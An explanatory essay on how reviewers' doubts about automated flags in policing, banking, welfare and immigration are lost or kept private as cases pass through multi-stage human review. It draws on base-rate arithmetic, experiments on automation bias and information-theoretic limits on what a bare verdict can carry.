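# How reviewers' doubts are lost in multi-stage human review of automated flags, and how dissent can be recorded

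## How a flagged case passes from software to reviewers to a decision

Banks, police forces, welfare agencies, hospitals and social media companies all handle more cases than their staff can look at one by one. Software first checks every payment, claim, X-ray or post and flags a small share for human attention. People, often several in turn, then judge each flagged case before anyone refuses a payment, recalls a patient or makes an arrest. This review chain begins with a first reviewer, who examines the evidence behind the flag, and ends with a decision-maker, a person or committee who can act on the case or leave it alone.

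The decision-maker often does not see what the first reviewer saw. Each stage passes the next a handoff record, which may be a form, a note, a score, a summary or a few spoken words. Some handoff records include reasons, but others contain only a verdict, a conclusion such as "confirmed" or "rejected", without the reasons for it or their strength. A first reviewer's doubt, meaning a reason to think that a verdict may be wrong, can affect the outcome only if it gets into something the decision-maker reads or hears.

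### From score to decision

The software first gives each case a score, typically an estimate of the probability that it is what the institution is looking for, such as fraud, a tumour or a wanted person. The institution sets a threshold, and the software flags cases that score above it. Cases below it go through without human review. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also flags more innocent ones. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log of live face recognition in London, gives a minimum setting of 0.64 for the deployments of 6 and 8 January. A badly placed threshold can miss the cases it is meant to catch. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, guidance on the Bank Secrecy Act from the council of US bank regulators, gives the example of a filter that responds only to more than $10,000 of cash in a day, although people who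 want to avoid a report commonly deposit slightly less.

The steps after a flag are easiest to follow in Detroit, because a lawsuit forced the police to write them down. Robert Williams sued the city after officers arrested him based on a false face recognition match, and the settlement terms are an exhibit to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). An investigator sends a still image, called the probe image, to the department's Crime Intelligence Unit. An examiner fills in a vetting form on the crime, the suspected role of the person in the picture and the quality of the image, and must refuse the request if the image is unsuitable. The examiner then searches a database that includes mugshots and compares the faces it returns with the probe image. If one looks like the person, a second examiner and a supervisor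 must agree, and all three sign.

The unit then writes an investigative lead report, which must list every feature of the probe image that could make the result less reliable (low light, few pixels, the angle of the face, something covering part of it). The investigator must attach the report to any warrant request for the person it names. According to the Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition Presentation to BOPC* (2024), a set of slides for the city's police commissioners, two commanding officers must also approve before investigators make an arrest or submit a warrant request. This brings the total to six people, including the investigator, before the case reaches a judge. Cases seldom go through every step. Detroit police ran nine searches in one recent year and got one lead, according to the local news outlet BridgeDetroit.

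Other chains are shorter, or pass along different things:

- In platform moderation, Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a post breaks a rule and a separate system that deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to human reviewers.
- In benefit fraud, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes how Britain's Department for Work and Pensions scores requests for an early benefit payment and refers the high-risk ones to an employee, who approves or declines.
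- In fingerprint search, a database returns a list of candidate prints, an examiner compares them with the mark from the scene, and a second examiner verifies any identification.
- In breast screening, two readers in many programmes judge each mammogram, sometimes with software that marks or scores suspicious areas, and a third reader or a panel settles disagreements.
- In bank transaction monitoring, software raises an alert, an investigator writes up a conclusion and any recommendation, and an officer or committee decides whether to file a suspicious activity report with the government.

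These chains differ considerably in what the next person sees. The British benefits employee sees no risk rating, is not told that a model made the referral, and also receives control cases that the model did not flag as high-risk. The department does this to counter human bias. Automation bias, for example, is the tendency to accept an automated output and search less for evidence against it. The employee is both first reviewer and decision-maker, so a doubt about a payment cannot be lost in a handoff before the decision. *How review teams work* explains that Meta's reviewers work through a queue of posts. When they find a violation, they mark the policy it breaks, according to *How technology helps prioritize review*. A policy label alone does not record how close the call was.

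### Why most flags for rare events are wrong

Take 100,000 cases, of which 100 are real. The software catches 90% of the real ones, which gives 90 flags. It also wrongly flags about 0.81% of the other 99,900, which gives roughly 810 more. The first reviewers therefore receive about 900 flags, of which 90, or 10%, are right. (The ten real cases that the software missed never enter the chain, and no reviewer can rescue them.)

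An error rate under 1% is respectable, but the example has 999 innocent cases for every real one. The software therefore flags far more innocent cases than real ones, even though it catches most of the real ones.

A reviewer who then looks at the evidence needs a way to combine it with this starting point. The usual tool is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the flag is right than if it is wrong. With odds in place of percentages, the update is a single multiplication:

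$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The odds that a flag in the example is right are 90 to 810, or 1 to 9. Say the first reviewer finds a feature that turns up in 90% of right flags and in 10% of wrong ones. Its likelihood ratio is 9, and

$$\frac{1}{9} \times 9 = 1$$

which means even odds, or a probability of 50%. Counting cases gives the same answer, since 81 of the 90 right flags have the feature and so do 81 of the 810 wrong ones. The reviewer has found good evidence, and the flag is still a coin toss.

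The flag works the same way. It is about 111 times as probable for a real case as for an innocent one (90% divided by 0.81%), so it raises the odds that a case is real from 1:999 to 1:9. A reviewer who doubts a flag has usually found evidence with a likelihood ratio below 1, which lowers the odds, while one who doubts a rejection has found evidence with a ratio above 1, which raises them.

Figures from banks are similar to those in the example. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that one community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, opened 60 investigations and filed nine reports. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a banking industry survey by the Bank Policy Institute, counted about 16 million alerts and over 640,000 reports in 2017, about one report for every 25 alerts. *Detecting Financial Crimes*, a Columbia University white paper, puts the average rate of false positives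 at 90–95%.

These figures show that bank reviewers close far more cases than go on to a report, but they don't directly measure how many flags were wrong. An alert that ends without a report may have been a software mistake or a real case that an analyst wrongly closed, and the totals don't distinguish between the two. Some reports also begin with a tip from staff rather than an alert.

Even when a system looks for something rare, most of its flags can be right if its false flag rate is low compared with the rate of real cases. London's live face recognition is one such system. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports ten false alerts from more than three million faces, a rate of 0.0003%. At that rate, the 99,900 innocent cases in the example would produce less than one wrong flag, and nearly every flag would be right even though real cases are just as rare.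 The local news site SE Londoner reports that 87.5% of alerts were false in 2020 and 0.56% in 2025.

Even when a match is correct, someone must still decide what to do about it. The Metropolitan Police logged 12 alerts from an estimated 18,285 faces in Ilford on 6 January 2026 and classed all 12 as true. Seven led to an arrest, two to some other outcome and three to no action.

### What a doubt can be about

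Some doubts concern the quality of the evidence, such as a dark image or a face captured from above. Detroit's lead report is partly meant to pass these doubts on. They are the easiest kind to record on a form because an examiner can list defects without disagreeing with anybody.

A doubt about identity is different, since a sharp image can still show the wrong person. According to the standard warning in Detroit's lead report, any match the software returns is false if the suspect has no photograph in the database. Nobody can tell from the two faces alone whether this has happened. Identity doubts also arise at the end of the process, when officers stop someone in the street. SE Londoner describes a man named Thompson whom London officers held for 30 minutes and threatened with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents.

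An analyst could accept every figure in an alert and still doubt that the case meets the rule for filing a report. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury bureau that collects suspicious activity reports, says that a bank does not have to file one merely because payments are near the $10,000 reporting threshold. For the duty to apply, the bank must know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer arranged the payments to evade reporting.

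Finally, a reviewer may see that someone has skipped a check. Detroit police accused a woman named Woodruff of a carjacking after a face recognition match. Woodruff was pregnant, but the witnesses had not described the carjacker as pregnant. Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues* reports that the lead detective knew about the discrepancy and did not go back to the witnesses. This kind of doubt doesn't yet show who is guilty, but it identifies a question that somebody could still answer, often with little effort.

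Any of these doubts can be that a case may be innocent or that it is being dropped too soon. The first is more familiar. FFIEC notes, for example, that an inheritance, a gift or the sale of a house can set off an alert simply because the customer does not normally receive such sums. The second deserves as much attention, because where most flags are wrong, rejecting them is the safe habit. A reviewer who rejected all 900 flags in the example would be right 90% of the time but would lose every real case the software had found.

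Closing a case tends to require less paperwork than sending it forward. At the community bank in GAO's figures, some 6,940 alerts ended without an investigation, so for nearly all of them whoever closed the alert was in effect the decision-maker. FFIEC asks banks in its guidance to document the specific reason for filing or not filing, but it also refers examiners to newer answers from the regulators, in which FinCEN states that banks have no duty to document a decision not to file. If a bank does document one, a short statement is usually enough. An analyst who thinks a colleague closed a case too early may therefore find no reasons on file to argue with. Similarly, in Detroit a lead goes forward with a list of its weaknesses, but when a search produces no lead, the rules require the unit only to tell the investigator so.

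### Where a doubt can fail

An examiner in a chain like Detroit's might compare a dark probe image with a mugshot and think the ears do not look right. That doubt can be lost at four points.

1. The examiner never forms the doubt or never writes it down. Perhaps the software ranked this mugshot first, and the examiner stopped looking once the general shape of the face seemed to fit.
2. The examiner has the doubt, but the form asks for a verdict, and "possible match, though the ears trouble me" goes forward as "match". The organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon called this uncertainty absorption: people pass on their inferences in place of the evidence they drew them from.
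3. The remark about the ears gets into the first report and drops out in a later retelling, for instance when the investigator summarises the case for a commanding officer.
4. The remark reaches the commanding officer, who misreads it as a formality, or who understands it perfectly well and goes ahead.

The last of these covers two different events. If the officer misreads the remark, the doubt is lost even though the whole remark arrived. If the officer understands it, weighs it against other evidence and proceeds, the chain has worked, even if the arrest later turns out to be a mistake. *Who Makes the Final Decision about Filing a SAR?* (Callaway, Kruhm and Castaneda, 2021) describes a routine case of the second event in banking. A business unit believes a report is unnecessary because it knows the customer, but the bank's compliance officer believes the bank should file one. The compliance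 officer, who makes the decision, hears the unit's objection and rejects it.

It is hard for an outsider to tell whether a doubt was lost or rejected, because the bank files the same report and the police make the same arrest either way. The outcome is therefore poor evidence of whether anything went wrong, or what. A better test is whether the decision-maker could have stated the doubt at the time and given a reason for setting it aside. An outsider can apply that test only if someone recorded both the doubt and the answer to it. The FFIEC says that a bank that leaves filing decisions to a committee should have a clearly defined process for resolving differences of opinion. Such a process helps with disagreements that reach the committee, but not with an analyst's doubt that was lost two stages earlier.

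## Why the first reviewer's doubt is often not formed or not written down

A first reviewer usually knows that software flagged the case, and often sees the software's score, label or ranking too. This information is useful because a flag raises the odds that a case is real. But it can also affect how hard the reviewer looks for reasons to disagree, and a reviewer who doesn't look for them may have no doubt to record.

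*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains that automation bias leads to errors of commission and omission. A bank analyst makes an error of commission by reporting a customer because of an alert, even though the file contains proof of a legitimate house sale. A radiologist makes an error of omission by missing a tumour because the software did not mark it.

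### How the software's output changes a reviewer's judgement

Fingerprint examination provides one of the few experiments on professionals doing their ordinary work. Fingerprint search software lists the most similar candidates first. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) added altered lists to the workload of 23 qualified examiners, who believed they were doing casework.

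Each of 160 marks of low or medium quality had five candidate lists. One list did not contain the true match, and the other four had it at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom. The lists had ten candidates for half the marks and twenty for the other half. Examiners had to compare the mark with every candidate and call each one an identification, an exclusion or inconclusive, for a total of 55,200 comparisons.

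At first sight, the order made no difference. Depending on its position, examiners wrongly excluded the true match or called it inconclusive in 26% to 31% of comparisons, and the differences between positions were not statistically significant. But examiners spent longer on the true match when it was at the top, and quick comparisons went wrong more often than slow ones. When Dror and Wertheim put time and position into the same regression, they found that position mattered in quick comparisons and faded in slow ones. An examiner in a hurry was more likely to miss the match if it was anywhere below first place. (Nobody assigned the examiners to hurry, so haste may not be what caused the errors.)

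Wrong identifications were rare. There were 49, of which 37 may have been clerical slips, because the examiner had marked more than one match in a list that could contain only one. With or without these slips, the wrong identifications clustered in the top two places on the list. In the twenty-candidate lists that contained the true match, examiners made only four wrong identifications, and each time the true match was further down. These examiners had to finish the list, but some jurisdictions let an examiner stop at the first identification. An examiner who stopped there would not have seen the true match, and so would have missed a reason to doubt the identification.

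These systems are now old, and the database held only about 3,000 sets of prints. A larger database turns up more near-identical prints from different people, so the error rates are not a reliable guide to current casework. The effect of rank is more likely to still hold, since it seems to come from how people divide their attention.

A reviewer could also look as carefully as before but become more willing to say yes. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, ran an experiment that can distinguish between these explanations. They recruited 376 paid volunteers and analysed the answers of 343, after dropping those who misjudged pairs of celebrities. With no time limit, the volunteers rated twelve pairs of unfamiliar faces on a seven-point scale for how certain they were that each pair showed the same person or different people.

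One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which one group were told came from a computer and another were told came from a human. For each pair, half of the volunteers who saw labels saw "same person" and the other half saw "different people".

| Label on the pair | Same-person pairs judged "same" | Different-person pairs judged "same" | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Criterion (*c*) |
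|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how much evidence they want before they say yes. If *H* is the share of same-person pairs that people judge "same" and *F* is the share of different-person pairs that they judge "same", then

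$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

where *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and a higher *c* means that the person wants to see more resemblance before answering "same".

The labels had no clear effect on *d′*, meaning volunteers could still tell the faces apart about as well as before. But the labels did shift *c*, as volunteers needed less resemblance to judge two faces the same after a "same" label than after a "different" one. In the middle of the scale the shift was a full step, enough to turn "I am not sure" into "I am somewhat certain this is the same person" and so remove the doubt that a later reader of the file would most want to know about.

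The shift also makes a confirmation weaker evidence. A "same" answer has a likelihood ratio of about 3.7 (70% divided by 19%) without a label and about 2.9 after a "same" label.

Some of this was reasonable. Half of the labels were wrong overall, but the volunteers couldn't have known that, and anyone who thinks a computer is usually right should move towards its answer. But the reviewer's own impression then gets mixed with the software's, and a later reader can't separate them. Asking reviewers whether they trust the software won't reveal much about its influence. More volunteers said they distrusted other people (18%) than computers (8%), yet both kinds of label had the same effect.

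Later experiments, also on faces, suggest that the pull is stronger when the faces are harder to compare or people are short of time. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found the first effect with masked faces in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, and *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) reports the second. The 2025 paper also describes an earlier experiment by Fysh and Bindemann, with an invented algorithm that was right in 60% of trials, wrong in 20% and undecided in the rest. People followed its labels despite being told to ignore them, so a warning alone is unlikely to be enough.

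Reviewers may still do better with software than without it. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) notes that modern systems often match faces much better than the average person. According to its title, the software helps people catch rare mismatches but can also bias them. A reviewer with good software can therefore get more cases right overall and still miss the ones the software gets wrong, which are the cases the institution added a human reviewer to catch.

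### Call workers who overruled wrong scores

Workers on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better than we would expect from these experiments. They decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect should lead to an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that turns administrative records into a risk score from 1 to 20. The county later discovered that the tool had miscalculated some of its inputs, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared the original and corrected versions with the workers' decisions on 11,802 calls where they had a real choice.

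The workers caught many scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of those with a higher true score to investigation, compared with about 30% of the rest. These decisions seem to have been right, since more than half of the investigated calls in the underscored group led the agency to offer the family services, compared with 15% of the other investigated calls in that range.

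Workers were less good at catching scores that were too high. The tool marked the highest-risk calls as "mandatory" investigations, although a worker could still decline one with a supervisor's approval. Workers investigated 66% of the calls with this label and 57% of those that had it by mistake, so they showed some discernment but still investigated most of the wrongly labelled calls. Not all of those investigations were mistakes, since most scoring errors were mild and the score was never meant to be the only consideration.

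De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers succeeded because they had heard the call itself, could find the correct values in the records from which the tool drew its inputs, and had learned the job before the tool existed. Howard's volunteers, by contrast, had only two photographs and a label. These reasons are plausible, but the study looked back at past decisions and could not test one reason against another. Its data, which end in 2017, also don't show whether workers who learned the job with a score in front of them would do as well.

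The study also counts decisions, and a doubt doesn't always change a decision. A worker who thought a score looked too high but sent the call to investigation anyway is counted as agreeing.

### Why a reviewer may keep a doubt private

The simplest reason is lack of time. The community bank in GAO's figures reviewed about 7,000 alerts in a year, or about 28 every working day. Spending ten minutes writing about each would take more than four and a half hours a day. If a manager sets a quota of finished cases, a case with a careful reservation counts the same as one that took a single click, and writing the reservation leaves the reviewer less time for the next case. A reservation may also prompt questions that take more time to answer.

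People also dislike giving bad news. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the MUM effect in 1970, for keeping "mum about undesirable messages". In their experiment, students heard that either good or bad news was waiting for another person, and had to tell that person to phone home. They were more willing to mention what kind of news it was when it was good. A doubt about a face match is bad news for the investigator who requested the search hoping for a lead, as is a doubt about a closed alert for the colleague who closed it. The experiment involved strangers and a private matter, so it doesn't show how large the effect is among colleagues whose job is to report problems.

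In *Organizational Silence* (2000), the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that managers who fear criticism and believe they know best tend to centralise decisions and give staff few ways to comment. Staff throughout the workplace can then come to share a belief that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. Even without fear of reprisals, believing that speaking up will change nothing can be enough to keep people silent.

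Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015), in *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*, tested whether hierarchy itself reduces what people pass upward. Economic theory gave them a reason to expect the opposite. In a model by Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, a middle manager who is unsure about a proposal should pass it up, because somebody above will probably catch a bad proposal, but nobody will look again at a good one the manager drops. The more superiors there are to check proposals, the more the manager should pass on. The same reasoning applies to a first reviewer who is unsure whether to close a flagged case.

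Reitzig and Maciejovsky analysed field data from a consumer goods company with about 50,000 employees, which began inviting staff to submit ideas in 2006. The data covered 9,765 assessments. A middle manager assessed each idea first. Ideas the manager judged relevant to the wider business went to senior managers, those judged to be of only local interest stayed with the manager and local colleagues, and those judged irrelevant were dropped without a second check. The researchers scored the hierarchy of each of the company's three product divisions by counting the units at every level, giving more weight to the upper levels.

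Managers in divisions with steeper hierarchies passed fewer ideas up, after statistical controls for the kind of idea, the length of its description, the manager's age, the size of the division and many other factors. Hierarchy made no difference when the same managers judged whether an idea was worth pursuing locally. This counts against the simpler explanation that managers in the steeper divisions were just harder to please. But the study covered only three divisions, and they may have differed in some other way that affected only what went to senior managers.

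In a laboratory follow-up, people became much less willing to pass ideas up when they believed they had little control over the final outcome. Fear of criticism for a mistake had only a small effect. If this carries over to review chains, a reviewer who never learns what became of earlier doubts may stop sending them, even if nobody punishes dissent. Objections are also probably harder to pass on than ideas. Reitzig and Maciejovsky cite research from the 1970s suggesting that subordinates were particularly reluctant to give superiors negative information.

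### How concern for reputation can hide a doubt

A reviewer who has time to write and no fear of giving bad news may still have a reason to conceal a doubt. The economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein explain why in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990). Their subject is investment managers, but the argument applies to any two people who judge the same case in turn while a superior tries to work out which of them is good at the job.

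Able reviewers tend to reach the same verdict because they pick up something real in the evidence, and when the evidence is misleading they tend to be wrong together. Less able reviewers respond to noise, so their verdicts scatter. Nobody knows who is able, including the reviewers themselves. Because agreement is a sign of ability, a superior who learns how a case turned out can judge a reviewer both by whether the verdict was right and by whether it matched the other reviewer's.

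Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose that half of all reviewers are able. Able reviewers always read a case the same way and are right 80% of the time, while the rest might as well toss a coin. Suppose also that right and wrong flags are equally common in this office, and that the superior takes both verdicts as honest. Bayes' rule then gives the probability, from the superior's point of view, that the second reviewer is able:

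| Second reviewer's verdict | It proves right | It proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the first | 65% | 46% |
| Disagrees with the first | 53% | 13% |

Being wrong in company costs the second reviewer little, but being wrong alone is a disaster.

A second reviewer may privately read the evidence the opposite way from the first. As far as this reviewer knows, the two are equally likely to be right. The second reviewer's expected rating is about 56% for agreeing (the average of the top row) and 33% for disagreeing. A reviewer who cares only about reputation will therefore agree and keep the contrary reading private.

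The result depends on able reviewers making the same mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, agreement would carry no information about ability, and the second reviewer would expect a rating of 45% whether or not they agreed with the first.

For a first reviewer, the earlier verdict comes from the software, and the same incentive to agree can arise if managers consider the software reliable. A reviewer who wrongly confirms a flag shares the mistake with an expensive system, while one who wrongly closes a flag is alone in it. When later reviewers copy an earlier reviewer's verdict, their agreement can look like new evidence. The model shows only that such an incentive can exist. Its strength depends on whether mistakes come to light and how much reviewers care about their standing compared with getting the case right.

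### When disagreeing takes more work than agreeing

Forms and procedures can add to these pressures by making one answer easier to give. At the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) recommends actions, and officials accept or reject each recommendation. Privacy International, a British campaign group, reported from training materials the department had disclosed that officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance. The group argued that this pushes officials towards accepting.

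The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which rules on freedom of information disputes, that it encourages staff to reject recommendations they consider inappropriate and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them (*Decision notice*, 2024). It added that accepting a recommendation doesn't by itself trigger action, because someone must still enter the action in a separate casework system. The commissioner accepted the Home Office's account of how staff use the tool and allowed it to keep parts of the user guides secret.

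These points are consistent with the report about explanations, because a department can sincerely encourage rejections and still ask for more work from the people who make them. The separate entry step does give staff another chance to reconsider.

Privacy International and the Home Office also disagree about how much harm could result if reviewers accept the tool's recommendations too easily. Privacy International says the training materials mention bail conditions, deportations and cases under the settlement scheme for EU citizens. The Home Office says the tool recommends only which case to work on next, never whether to grant or refuse an application or bail.

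In Allegheny County, a call gets the "mandatory" label if at least one child scores 18 or more on the part of the tool that predicts removal from the home. Workers can send such a call on for investigation without approval, but if they think it doesn't need investigating, they must talk to a supervisor and get approval.

A little algebra shows what such a step does to a doubt. Let *q* be the reviewer's estimate of the probability that a flag is wrong, *B* the value the reviewer places on stopping a wrong flag, *D* the harm of stopping a right one, and *k* the effort of overriding. An override is worthwhile to the reviewer when *qB* is greater than (1 − *q*)*D* + *k*, which rearranges to

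$$q > \frac{D + k}{B + D}$$

Suppose *B* and *D* are both 10. If an override takes no effort, the reviewer overrides whenever the flag is more likely wrong than right. If an override takes effort worth 4, the threshold rises from 50% to 70%, so a reviewer who thinks there is a 65% chance that the flag is wrong will confirm it.

There is a good case for some friction, however. People can be too quick to overrule software as well as too slow. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on "algorithm aversion", in which users who have seen a tool make a mistake stop following it even when its advice is useful. A call worker who wrongly overrides a flag and closes the case may also never learn what happened to the child, so the *D* in that worker's private calculation may be too small. Having to persuade a supervisor makes up for some of this.

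The Allegheny figures give this argument some support. Before the tool was introduced, workers investigated 58% of the calls that would have scored high enough for the "mandatory" label. Afterwards they investigated 71%, while the rate for all calls stayed at around 45%. The share of investigations that ended without either a new case or a link to an existing one fell from 63% to 56%. This suggests that the county was choosing its investigations better, but the score, the label and the approval rule were all introduced together, so the rule may have contributed little to the improvement. The rule did not stop workers from disagreeing, since they declined about a third of the calls that had the label.

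Extra steps for disagreeing can lead a reviewer to share a strong doubt. A worker who asks a supervisor for approval has told somebody about the problem, and an official who must explain a rejection has put the reason in writing. The doubts that disappear are the ones not quite strong enough to make a reviewer take these steps. If Privacy International has described the form correctly, an IPIC official who accepts a recommendation with serious misgivings need not write them down, and the acceptance can look the same as one made without hesitation. A compulsory box for reservations is an obvious response, although people can fill it in without thinking.

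Overruling the software is sometimes easier than agreeing with it. For example, closing a bank alert takes less paperwork than escalating it. The doubts most likely to be lost in this case are those of analysts who suspect that a case is real, but not strongly enough to justify the extra work.

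## What is lost when a judgement is passed on as a verdict

A reviewer may be willing to share a doubt, but the form may have room only for "confirmed" or "rejected". The next person then can't tell a confident confirmation from a hesitant one.

### Uncertainty absorption

In *Organizations* (1958), March and Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for passing on a conclusion without the evidence behind it. For example, a fingerprint examiner may have worked from a smudged print with several details that matched and one that didn't, but the detective receives only the word "identification".

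March and Simon also argued that, whoever has the formal authority, to a large extent "the effective discretion is exercised at the points of uncertainty absorption" (quoted in Deimen and Szalay, 2015, *Information, Authority, and Smooth Communication in Organizations*). A commanding officer who sees only the word "match" can refuse an arrest because the timing is bad, but not because the ears look wrong, since the examiner has in effect already decided whether the faces match.

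March and Simon thought that people use uncertainty absorption to gain power, sometimes unconsciously. Reviewers in a chain may not want that power. A hesitant examiner may write "match" expecting the officer to check it, while the officer approves the arrest because they assume the examiner already did.

In Deimen and Szalay's model, one division of a firm sees market research and advises another division, which makes the decision. The two divisions want somewhat different things. The adviser passes on its conclusion but never the underlying results, and the other division follows the advice exactly, so the outcome is the same as if the adviser had made the decision itself. But this only happens because headquarters chooses the research to remove any predictable bias from the advice. Advisers in real institutions often have less influence.

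Influence can also come from choosing what others will look at. Deimen and Szalay retell a case from the 1950s in which a manufacturer's controller asked for a second bid, chose the consulting firm that would make it, and requested a memorandum on how to compare the two bids. The staff recommended the controller's firm, and the controller said the decision had been entirely theirs. The firm may have been recommended only because its bid was better.

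In *Information and Communication in Organizations*, Deimen and Szalay separate two reasons why information is lost on its way to a decision-maker. People reduce what they know to the part that matters for their own purposes, and they sometimes hold things back because they disagree with the decision-maker about what to do. The first can happen in good faith and can do significant harm by itself.

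### Strong, weak and no evidence

In the example from the first section, the first reviewers receive 900 flags, 90 right and 810 wrong. Suppose they find strong evidence in 50% of the right flags, weak evidence in 30% and none in 20%. For the wrong flags, the figures are 2%, 18% and 80%.

| Evidence found | Right flags | Wrong flags | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
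| Strong | 45 | about 16 | 25 | 74% |
| Weak | 27 | about 146 | 1.7 | 16% |
| None | 18 | 648 | 0.25 | 3% |

If reviewers write "confirmed" whenever they find any evidence, they confirm 72 right flags and 162 wrong ones. A decision-maker who knows these figures but sees only the verdict can infer only that a confirmed flag has a 31% chance of being right.

Suppose the institution acts only when a flag is at least 50% likely to be right. With a graded message, the decision-maker can act on the strong cases (45 right flags and about 16 wrong ones). With the bare verdict, no case reaches 50%, so the decision-maker can't act on any of them, including the 45 right flags for which a reviewer found strong evidence.

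The bare verdict can also lead the decision-maker to act on too many cases. If the institution requires only a 25% chance that a case is right, the decision-maker will act on all 234 confirmed cases. Most of these are weak cases with a 16% chance of being right, and the number of wrong actions rises from about 16 to 162. A decision-maker who takes "confirmed" at face value will also act on all 234.

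Reviewers could avoid both problems by writing "confirmed" only when the evidence is strong. The word would then mean a 74% probability, and a decision-maker with a 50% threshold would lose nothing. Two boxes are therefore enough when the institution has one decision to make and the reviewers know its threshold.

But "rejected" would now cover about 839 cases, of which 5% are real, and the weak cases would be mixed in with those that have no evidence at all. If a phone call is worth making whenever a case has at least a one in ten chance of being real, somebody should call about the 173 weak cases, which include 27 real ones, but nobody could tell which cases those were. Reviewers who closed them with misgivings would have had good reason for their doubts but no way to pass them on.

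### Why later stages cannot recover the loss

Information theory has a general result about this, the data processing inequality. Let *X* be whether the flag is right, *Y* what the reviewer finds, and *Z* the handoff record. If the record depends on the truth only through what the reviewer found, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where *I* is mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In words, the record can't tell anyone more about the flag than the reviewer's findings did, and no later stage can recover from a message what the message left out. The two sides are equal only if the record keeps everything in the findings that bears on whether the flag is right.

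Before the review, the uncertainty about each flag in the example is 0.47 bits. The three grades remove 0.16 bits of this on average, while a verdict that lumps strong and weak evidence together removes 0.10, so about a third of what the reviewers learned is lost. If the reviewers write "confirmed" only for strong evidence, the verdict removes 0.13 bits.

The same inequality applies at every further handoff. A supervisor who receives only the word "confirmed" and writes a confident three-page report from it adds no information about whether the flag is right. Extra layers of approval help only if someone looks at something besides the record. For example, a supervisor who opens the original image is no longer limited by what the reviewer wrote.

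Engineers apply this idea when they design sensor networks. *Data Fusion Trees for Detection* (Tay, Tsitsiklis and Win, 2008) uses as its benchmark a network that sends every observation uncompressed to one centre, because no network of compressed reports can perform better.

### Reviewers in a line

A chain of reviewers might still recover from a poor message if each one found some new evidence. Since the 1960s, mathematicians and engineers have studied lines of people who each receive a short message, combine it with a private observation, and send a short message to the next person. Much of this work concerns a single machine with a tiny memory, but the same mathematics applies because the machine's memory at each step acts as a message to the next.

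Thomas Cover proved in 1969 that four possible messages are enough for the line to settle on the right answer to a yes/no question. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023), a survey, explains his method for observations with two possible values, such as coin tosses. Each message contains the current verdict and whether the current test is still succeeding. In one block of people, the test is for an unbroken run of observations favouring "yes", and in the next it is for a run favouring "no". The verdict changes only if the run lasts for the whole block. Cover made the blocks gradually longer, at a rate that lets runs favouring the right answer keep succeeding while runs favouring the wrong answer eventually stop.

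This method requires everyone to know their position in the line. Cover acknowledged that a machine would need an outside clock, and Chandrasekaran (1970), in *Finite-memory hypothesis testing*, objected that several then-recent solutions to such problems contained hidden memory. The objection matters less for a review chain, where people generally know their stage.

Koplowitz later reduced the number of messages from four to three and showed in *Necessary and sufficient memory size for m-hypothesis testing* (1975) that two are not enough. The extra messages in Cover's method keep track of a test and don't express anyone's confidence, so the third message does not mean "unsure".

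Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, assumed that everyone follows the same rule, whatever their position. Errors then never disappear, however long the line. If there are *m* possible messages, the lowest error rate that the line can approach in the long run is

$$P^* = \frac{2\sqrt{\pi_0\pi_1\gamma^{\,m-1}} - 1}{\gamma^{\,m-1} - 1}$$

where π₀ and π₁ are the starting probabilities of the two answers and γ is the highest likelihood ratio that an observation can have divided by the lowest. (The formula applies when the messages can carry enough evidence to overcome the starting odds.)

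In the example, the starting probabilities are 10% and 90%, and γ is 25 divided by 0.25, or 100. With two messages, the limit is an error rate of 5.1%. A third message lowers it to 0.6%, and a fourth to 0.06%. One reviewer working alone, who acts only on strong evidence, misjudges 6.8% of the flags. Adding an endless line of reviewers who follow the same rule and pass on only their verdicts would barely lower that rate.

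Errors may persist even in a long line of reviewers if none of them can find nearly conclusive evidence. Papastavrou and Athans (1992), in *Distributed detection by a large team of sensors in tandem*, studied a line in which each person sends one of two messages. They found that errors vanish as the line grows only if there is no limit to how strong an individual observation can be. A prison record showing that the suspect was in custody at the time is close to conclusive, but a vague resemblance is not.

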